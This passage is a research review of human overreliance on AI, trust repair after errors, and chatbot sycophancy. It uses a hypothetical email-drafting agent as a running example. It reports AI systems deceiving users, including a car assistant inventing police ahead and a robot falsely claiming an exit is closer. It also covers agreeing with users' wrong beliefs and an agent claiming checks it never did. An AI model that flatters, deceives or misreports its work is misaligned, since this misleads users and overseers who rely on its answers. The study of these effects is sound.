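Biswas and Lin did not record whether the answers were right, so their figures combine acceptance of right and wrong answers. Who was asking and what they asked about seem to matter at least as much as how the chatbot worded its answer. In the most sceptical tenth of the longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the claims they responded to. These sceptical conversations were much more common for technical help than for writing.

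### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance isn't inevitable, because people weigh whether engaging with an explanation is worth the effort. This would make sense of many of these results. They tested the idea by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI's help, while varying the effort involved and the benefits of doing the work. Explanations reduced overreliance when checking them took less effort than solving the maze. In a large maze, for example, checking whether a marked route runs into a wall can be much easier than finding a route.

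The same reasoning applies to the email agent. If w is the chance that a draft is wrong, and a check would always reveal the mistake, then checking is worthwhile when

w × (harm from sending a wrong draft) > (cost of checking)

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that one draft in ten has the wrong price and sending a wrong one does 50 units of harm. Checking a draft then prevents 5 units of harm on average. If the user has to open the price list and find the product, and that effort is as bad for her as 8 units of harm, she is better off approving the draft without checking. If the agent shows her the relevant line of the list, with its date, next to the draft, the effort might fall to 1 unit, and she should check.

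A reassuring explanation makes checking seem less worthwhile. If the agent writes, "I've double-checked the price for you," she may come to believe that only one draft in a hundred is wrong. Checking would then seem worth only 0.5, so she would skip even the easy check. That is fine if the agent really is that accurate, but if one draft in ten is still wrong, the explanation has made her less likely to catch the mistake.

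Explanations therefore help people catch mistakes when they make the mistakes easier to find. Theta's explanations mostly didn't, because a reader who didn't know the facts had no easy way to test them. Anyone who compared the contradictory population figures, however, could see the problem. Links made checking possible, but most participants were unwilling to make the effort to open and read a page.

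None of these experiments attached explanations to an agent's permission requests. Researchers could test this by planting wrong prices in some of an agent's draft emails and giving users a request with no explanation, one with a reassuring reason, or one with the dated line from the price list. If explanations help only when they make checking easy, only the price-list line should lead users to approve fewer wrong prices without rejecting more good drafts. Even that line would help only with the mistake it exposes, so users could still fail to notice that an email is addressed to the wrong client.

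## Do apologies restore too much trust?

Suppose the email agent sends a client the wrong price, then tells its user, "I'm sorry. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." She may let it send the next email sooner than if it had said nothing. That is a mistake if nothing about the agent has changed.

After an error, a system can try to repair trust by apologising, explaining the error, promising to do better or denying the error, according to Esterwood and Robert (2022). Studies of trust repair mostly count it as a success if trust goes back up, which is an odd standard if the machine is as unreliable as before. Repair is excessive if people then rely on the system more than its chance of making another error justifies.

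### What a real fix is worth

Suppose the agent gets the price wrong in 20% of its drafts. As before, sending a wrong price does 50 units of harm, and checking a draft always reveals the mistake but takes the user effort equivalent to 5 units. An apology alone leaves the error rate at 20%, but if the developers have also fixed the fault, the rate falls to 5%.

| After the apology | Wrong drafts per 100 | Loss if she checks every draft | Loss if she checks none |
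| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing fixed | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Fault fixed | 5 | 500 | 250 |

The apology may sound the same in both cases, but if it leads her to stop checking, she loses an extra 500 units in the first and saves 250 in the second.

The agent's later record can help her tell whether the apology came with a fix. She should stop checking once she expects fewer than one draft in ten to be wrong. That takes five correct drafts in a row if she starts out thinking half of apologies come with a fix, and 13 if she thinks only one in five do. One new mistake cuts the odds of a fix to a quarter of what they were.

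The apology itself is evidence of a fix only if the agent is more likely to apologise when there has been one. If a chatbot apologises after every complaint, the apology doesn't help users judge whether its next answer will be reliable.

People consider a system's track record when they can see it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites research in which people relied more on advice from systems they had observed to be more accurate. It also notes that nobody knows how well people adjust their reliance over repeated, natural conversations, the way most people now encounter AI.

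### Incompetence and dishonesty

Much of the theory comes from research on how people forgive each other. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, had 200 students play a manager hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a video interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her references had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. Some students heard that she hadn't known the tax code, others that she had done it on purpose. She then either apologised and took responsibility or denied everything and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent.

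The table shows how willing students were to hire her, on a seven-point scale.

| Accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance, no ruling | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty, no ruling | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Dishonesty, found guilty | 4.07 | 2.82 |

When there was no ruling on guilt, an apology worked better for people accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better for people accused of dishonesty. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that even competent people sometimes fail, so one failure is weak evidence about someone's ability, and an apology suggests the person will do better. But people assume that only dishonest people cheat, so admitting to it once is enough to convince them that someone is dishonest.

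Neither response repaired trust completely. In a pilot study, other students' willingness to hire fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when they heard the accusation of ignorance, so an apology recovered roughly two thirds of the loss. According to *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007), saying nothing isn't a good alternative, because someone who stays silent neither answers the accusation nor promises to improve.

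Kim and colleagues worry that liars are punished too little. Students rated a guilty applicant's integrity at 2.72 when she had lied about her dishonesty and 2.63 when she had confessed. Her ratings were similarly close on most of the measures, but when students decided whether to hire her, lying lowered her score by 1.25 points.

It's unclear how much of this applies to machines. A person who made a mistake through ignorance can study, whereas software may repeat the same fault until somebody changes it. One bad answer could therefore be stronger evidence of a program's incompetence than of a person's. Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) tested the theory with 82 people playing a competitive game in which a robot broke a promise. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), they found that an apology could help when people put the failure down to a lack of competence. In another robot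 study, *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology did, whichever kind of failure it followed. Generally trusting people were also more receptive to apologies, which is a concern if they already trust machines too much.

### Saying sorry at the right moment

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a robot in an online simulation led people to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. Then a fire alarm went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away.

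After a detour, some people saw the robot apologise ("I'm very sorry it took so long to get here") or promise to be a better guide next time. Others saw nearly the same words only after the alarm sounded, when they had to choose an exit. The table gives the share who followed the robot out. The last two figures combine apologies and promises, and come from a follow-up, *When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018).

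| What the robot did | Followed it to the exit |
| --- | --- |
| Took the direct route | 71% |
| Took a detour and said nothing | 24% |
| Took a detour and apologised or promised straight away | 40% |
| Took a detour and apologised or promised during the emergency | 79% |

A sentence at the right moment made people as willing to follow the bad guide as the good one, although they had no evidence that the bad guide had improved. An empty speech bubble at the same moment had no significant effect, so the words seem to have mattered.

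Early messages may still have helped. With only 59 people in the two early groups combined, the difference between 40% and 24% narrowly misses significance (p is about 0.06). The evidence that timing matters is also stronger for promises than for apologies, because early and late apologies didn't differ significantly.

Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" is weaker than a concrete promise about "this time" because next time may never come. Nayyar and Wagner repeated the experiment and found a similar gap, with 23% of people following the robot after an early message and 70% after a late one. But they excluded 234 people who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. The late message stayed up while the robot was in view, so people who followed the robot had more time to read it than people who left another way. The exclusions could therefore exaggerate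 the effect. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since 68% still followed when the message disappeared after five seconds.

Without the emergency and the visible timer, the gap shrank to 8 percentage points (42% against 50%), which could easily be due to chance. Someone approving an email usually isn't in an emergency, so the effect may be much weaker for them.

In a newer experiment, *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat-based AI assistant. They trusted the assistant more if it admitted its mistakes than if it didn't, and, unlike in the previous study, early admissions tended to work better. The two results may be compatible, because someone building a car has to decide almost at once whether to follow the next instruction, so an early apology also comes just before a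 decision.

These results don't show that the late apology led people into error. The robot's exit was real and about as close as the marked one, so following it did no harm. The clearest sign of overtrust comes from a different message in the 2015 experiment. When the robot said, "This exit is closer," significantly more people followed it than when it gave no message after a detour. The exit wasn't noticeably closer, but with 30 seconds left, people had little chance to check.

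### When the errors continue

People who hear only one apology have nothing to compare it with. *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) describes a study in which a robot co-worker made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. The study had 240 participants, according to Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’*. After three mistakes, none of these strategies fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in participants' eyes.

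Esterwood and Robert treat this as a problem, since people may give up on a robot that could have learned to do better. *When Robots Say No* adds that trust may not have had time to recover between mistakes. But the result is mostly reassuring about overtrust, because each new mistake showed participants that the last apology hadn't come with a fix. In the earlier example, three errors in ten drafts would be about 19 times as likely from the unfixed agent as from the fixed one, so a user would be right to stop believing its apologies.

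*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot promised to improve and then failed again, and trust fell further than if the robot had said nothing. This should discourage empty promises, but only where people notice the second failure. If the agent gets a price wrong again and the client pays without complaining, the agent's promise will seem to have been kept.

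Across studies, the average effect of trust repair is small. Esterwood and Robert later pooled 22 robot studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared some form of repair with none. Apologies and explanations worked best. The overall effect was statistically significant, but in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025), Esterwood calls it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that apologies routinely restore too much trust. But an average can hide large effects at particular moments, and the emergency experiments may have found such an effect.

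### Whether people come back to a chatbot

Few experiments on chatbot apologies measure what people do next. In Konopka and Wiesche's *Can "AI" Repair Trust?* (2025), a chatbot misunderstood people or failed to understand them at all. Apologising, showing what had influenced the chatbot's answer, and offering alternatives to choose from each raised people's trust compared with no repair, but asking the user for help did not.

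Their 2026 experiment, with 261 participants, also recorded whether people kept using the chatbot. According to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, apologies and follow-up questions restored rated trust about as well as explanations and alternative options did, but explanations led significantly more people to continue. Continued use isn't necessarily overreliance. People who now understand why the chatbot failed may be able to avoid the problem, or may only feel that they can.

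Another experiment measured reliance directly. An adviser, either an AI or a human expert, helped people estimate weights from pictures or score how attractive someone was. It gave good estimates at first, then made an obvious error and in most versions apologised. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards its advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

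Someone who guesses 60 kg, is advised that the answer is 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has given the advice a weight of 0.5. According to OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, this weight fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI's advice and 0.34 for the human expert's. A simple apology from the AI restored neither reliance on its advice nor confidence in it.

Adding a cause to the apology did help when people were estimating weights, and blaming something outside the AI worked better than blaming the AI itself. The internal explanation was that the tool didn't yet support certain features in the image. The external one was that the information people had fed into it hadn't included similar images. For someone deciding whether to rely on the next estimate, both mean nearly the same thing, that the AI can't handle pictures like this one and nobody has fixed it. It would be reasonable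 to rely on the AI again for ordinary pictures but not for unusual ones like this. If people relied on it more just because the apology placed the fault outside the AI, the apology misled them.

The opposite strategy can work better when trust is measured by ratings. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, trust recovered slightly more when the AI took the blame (3.99) than when it blamed outside causes (3.77). The difference explained less than 1% of the variation, and the two studies used very different tasks, so they don't really contradict each other. But ratings and behaviour have also differed within a single experiment. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people trusted a robot with a modern synthetic voice more during a game, yet said in questionnaires that they trusted it less.

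### A promise or a repair?

In most of these experiments, people couldn't tell whether an apology came with a fix. The emergency robot promised to do better but gave no reason to believe it would. The chatbots explained what caused their errors, which can help people predict the next error but doesn't prevent it. Participants in the three-mistake study, however, could learn from experience that nothing had been fixed.

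*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares different responses from a robot after a failed delivery. One version said, "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." Another explained that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a staff member had cleaned the lens. People then chose whether to send the robot out alone or control it themselves, and the long explanation repaired trust best. That is a good result if the lens really was clean. But participants couldn't check the explanation, at least until the next delivery, so a false one might have repaired trust just as well.

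Correcting a mistake is harder to fake than apologizing for it. But according to *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, much of the research on robots has focused on what they say after an error, and researchers have only recently begun to study what they do. Even a visible correction shows only that the robot can fix that error, and the robot may still repeat it.

To separate the two kinds of apology properly, researchers would have to give every participant an apology in the same words, reduce the error rate for only half of them, and then count how many wrong outputs each group accepted. Participants would also need enough tasks to notice the difference. If the error rate is 20% without the fix and 5% with it, someone who sees only three more outputs has about a 51% chance of seeing no errors even without the fix.

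### Sorry, without saying what for

An apology can also hide what kind of failure it was. Rogers, Webber and Howard studied this in a driving simulation at Georgia Tech, which EEDesignIt's *Do Robots Lie?* describes. Participants first answered a survey about their trust in the AI, then had to rush a dying friend to hospital. The car's assistant warned them of police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. There were no police. When the drive was over, the assistant did one of the following:

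- admitted the deception and apologised
- did the same in more emotional language
- apologised and explained that it had lied to stop them driving recklessly
- said only "I am sorry"
- offered no apology at all

None of these fully restored trust, but the bare "I am sorry" restored the most. Among the apologies that admitted the lie, the one with an explanation worked best. The experiment measured trust with questionnaires and ended after one drive, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed the assistant's next warning.

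The accountant experiments suggest why the bare apology worked. The tax return was the same in every version, but students reacted differently depending on whether they thought the applicant had been ignorant or dishonest. People tend to assume that a machine that says something false has malfunctioned, so if the assistant apologises without mentioning the lie, they may think they are forgiving a faulty sensor. Their trust then recovers because they misunderstood what happened, and they trust the assistant's intentions too much.

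The paper on apologies and weight estimates suggests that a "deceitful" apology, which blames outside causes for the AI's own error, might sometimes be acceptable, for instance to keep people calm while they rely on a navigation aid in danger. The lie may be justified if the aid is still a driver's best guide, but it would also keep her following an aid she ought to switch off.

Suppose the email agent told its user that it had checked the price list when it hadn't, and then wrote, "I'm sorry about the price." She would probably look more carefully at the next price, but she would have no reason to doubt the agent the next time it said it had checked something.

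## Does agreeing with the user mislead more than polite wording?

A chatbot is sycophantic when it changes its answer to match what the user seems to believe, whereas politeness only affects the wording. Suppose a price has risen from $40 to $45, and a user asks her email agent, "It's still $40, isn't it?" If the agent replies, "Sorry to be a nuisance, but it's $45 now," it is polite and correct. If it says "Yes" because she seems to believe the price is still $40, it is sycophantic, even if it sounds curt.

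Agreement can mislead because people treat it as evidence. Suppose the user is right about prices 70 times in 100. An honest agent confirms 63 of her 70 right beliefs and 6 of her 30 wrong ones, so when it agrees with her, there is a 91% chance that she is right. A sycophantic agent confirms the same 63 right beliefs but 24 of the wrong ones, so its agreement means only a 72% chance, barely above the 70% before she asked. If she can't tell the two agents apart, she will be far too confident after hearing from the sycophantic one. Friendlier wording from the honest agent wouldn't change the 91% chance.

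### How training can reward agreement

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post about agreeable AI, summarises a 2023 study of those judgments by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. People more often preferred answers that matched the user's views, and models trained to predict people's preferences more often rated such answers higher. Both sometimes favoured a persuasive sycophantic answer over a correct one. A chatbot trained to earn high ratings can therefore learn to agree with users, even if nobody intended it.

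In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. According to Lee, the company had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened another signal that had limited sycophancy.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report the most thorough study of how sycophancy affects people. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

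The figures behind the 49% are in percentage points, not relative increases. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models 48 points more often, or about 87%, which is more than twice the human rate. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature on some work. The 49 seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the main text gives no human rate for the harmful actions.

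The rates for advice questions and harmful actions also leave out replies that didn't clearly take a side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to advice questions clearly took a side, so the 87% doesn't mean that chatbots approve of nearly everything. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models still endorsed far more than people did when the researchers counted the unclear replies in various ways.

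In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people. Meng argues that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk in everyday life, where they also flatter each other. Cheng and colleagues respond that they chose people with no stake in the conflict because many users expect a neutral outside opinion from AI. They got similar results with judgments from paid online workers, but they don't know how a user's friends would compare. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes from both the letter and the reply.

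This is a reasonable objection to the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people, but it matters much less for the experiments, because they compared agreeable AI with disagreeable AI.

### What agreement did to people

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts. The forum had judged all four writers to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

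The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI took their side. All the scales go up to seven.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
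| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

After discussing a real conflict with the sycophantic chatbot, people felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, they apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages if the AI had disagreed with them, but in only 50% if it had agreed.

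If the Reddit forum's verdicts were right, participants in the first two experiments trusted the AI more when its advice was worse. This is better evidence of overtrust than most studies of courtesies provide, because the advice could be checked against those verdicts. The third experiment had no such standard, and the chatbot may have been correct to agree with some participants.

The experiments also had no neutral adviser. They compared an AI that approved of people's behaviour with one that condemned it, so the gap in trust may come partly from annoyance at the criticism. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

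### The same advice in a warmer tone

The first experiment, with 804 people, also varied agreement and tone separately. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend without changing its content. Participants read a reply that was either warm or neutral and either agreed or disagreed with them.

A warmer tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An experiment of this size would probably have detected an effect of about half a point. Agreement changed how right people felt by about two points, so in this setting it clearly mattered more than tone.

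The result may not apply to every kind of question. In the quiz described earlier, a warm tone roughly doubled the odds that people would accept a chatbot's wrong answer. The people taking that quiz mostly didn't know the facts, and the chatbot had no opinion of theirs to agree with. People judging their own behaviour have stronger views, and a friendly greeting may do little to change those views.

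The second experiment kept the tone neutral and told half the participants that a person had written the reply. This half trusted the adviser's competence 0.56 points more than those who thought it was an AI, but agreement swayed both groups equally. Someone can therefore be sceptical of AI and still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found something similar. All 2,610 participants used a sycophantic chatbot, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

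### Friendly agreement can look fake

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) found signs that combining agreement with warmth can reduce trust in a chatbot. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either came round to their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and was either full of compliments or neutral in tone. The table shows how authentic people found each version, on a seven-point scale.

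| Tone | Kept presenting both sides | Came round to the user's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic but made the neutral one seem more authentic. One participant compared the flattering version to a "yes man". Another, whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone, decided it agreed because he was making good points. If this pattern is real, compliments can alert people to sycophancy, which is harder to notice when a chatbot agrees without them.

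But the evidence for this pattern is fairly weak. The interaction was only modestly significant (p = 0.033), and the effect on trust was indirect, in that people who found the chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81. Because the topic was a matter of opinion, the experiment can't show whether anyone trusted the chatbot too much.

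Cheng and colleagues found a similar interaction, also only just significant. Their estimates seem to imply that agreement raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was neutral, but by almost nothing when it was warm. But agreement made people feel more in the right with either tone. So an AI that agrees warmly may gain less trust than one that agrees neutrally, and still be just as persuasive.

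Sycophancy may be more harmful when the adviser seems neutral. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, agreement had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

### When the question has a right answer

People seem to like agreement less when they want a fact. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Participants gave their own answer to each question before giving a final one. In between, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Half had standard ChatGPT, and half had a version that agreed with whatever they had said.

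With standard ChatGPT, 47 of 50 people consulted the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 with the sycophantic version. Trust ratings also fell among users of the sycophantic version, while they rose among users of standard ChatGPT.

This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings, but the two situations are very different. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may hope to hear that she is right, whereas someone who doesn't know when Napoleon died gains nothing from being told that her guess is right. Carro's chatbot also exaggerated its agreement, which made the sycophancy easy to notice. Carro excluded 70 participants, some because the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned and given them accurate answers, so the remaining participants saw unusually consistent sycophancy.

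Carro told half of each group the right answer after each question, to find out whether people objected to the chatbot agreeing with them or only to being misled. Carro concludes that they objected to the agreement, because even people who never learned the answers criticised it. But among users of the sycophantic chatbot, trust ratings fell significantly only for those who were told the answers, so seeing the mistakes may have mattered more than Carro suggests.

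Sixteen of the people who weren't told the answers kept using the sycophantic chatbot and followed it throughout, though 15 of them said afterwards that it wasn't reliable or accurate. They may have been relying on it without trusting it. But following a chatbot that always agrees with you only means keeping your own answer, so the 29 who "followed" it may include some who ignored it.

### Lower ratings for a more accurate chatbot

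People may also rate a chatbot lower for refusing to agree. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. They tested each version on ordinary knowledge questions and on common misconceptions, where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. They also described the same conflict to the model from each person's side and measured how often it told both that they had done nothing wrong.

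| Version | Right answers to ordinary questions | Right answers after pressure from the user | Took both sides of a conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Told to put accuracy first | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| No special instructions | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Told to be gently agreeable | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Told to agree above all | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The versions had about the same knowledge but differed in whether they kept a correct answer when the user disagreed. An ordinary knowledge test would not detect that difference.

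In one of two experiments with people, 200 Americans each discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. They trusted the accurate version less than the default one (3.73 against 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful than any of the others. They didn't rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the default. Naveed and Fain think this may be because the default is already quite sycophantic.

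The accurate version resisted pressure best, but people didn't trust it most. Participants were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to see which version was more accurate. The instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so people may have disliked how the accurate version expressed its disagreement rather than the disagreement itself.

A study by Hall and Hart, which Lee describes, also found that people preferred a validating chatbot. In it, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the conversation more with the validating chatbot and were keener to use it again, but those who used the challenging one wrote longer replies, developed their ideas further and felt they had learned more. The default model had much the same effects as the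 validating one.

But the study didn't measure whether the challenged group made better decisions. Naveed and Fain measured results in their second experiment, where 198 people revised emails using a chatbot's feedback. The final emails were about equally good whichever version of the chatbot people used. The feedback covered clarity, grammar and tone, where a sycophantic chatbot could still make useful suggestions. An email with a wrong price would be a harder test, because the user might insist the price was right.

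### Training a chatbot to be warm

Training a chatbot to be warm can make its answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

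The warm models gave wrong answers an average of 7.4 percentage points more often than the original models. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief with their question, and to about 12 when the user said they were sad. In one example, a sad user says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies mostly did as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself didn't cause the problem. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Just instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

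Ibrahim and colleagues didn't fully separate warmth from agreement, because they counted "validating language" as part of warmth. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may also start to validate their beliefs. The original replies came from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Companies with more elaborate training methods might avoid the problem.

The study tested models, not users, so it doesn't show whether people overtrusted the warm models. But if warmth also makes people more likely to accept answers, as the quiz suggested, the two effects would compound. Suppose a neutral chatbot is wrong 15 times in 100 and its user accepts half of those wrong answers, or seven or eight. If training it to be warm raises its errors to 22 and the user's acceptance rate to 67%, the user accepts about 15 wrong answers, twice as many. This is only a rough guide because it combines two uncertain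 estimates from different settings.

### What this means for an agent that asks permission

These experiments provide very little direct evidence about permission requests, because none of the chatbots asked for approval before acting. A question like "Shall I send this?" doesn't agree with anything the user has said, so people who trust a chatbot more when it takes their side in a quarrel won't necessarily trust an agent more when it asks permission.

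But sycophancy could matter once the user replies. Suppose a permission request prompts her to check a draft that correctly quotes the new price as $45, and she writes, "That should be $40, shouldn't it?" If the agent changes the price to $40 and apologises for the confusion, her check has introduced a mistake, and the agent's agreement makes her more confident in it.

She would be safer asking a question that doesn't reveal her opinion, such as "What price does the current list give?" Naveed and Fain's four versions were about equally accurate when the user expressed no view. Opening the list herself would be even safer.
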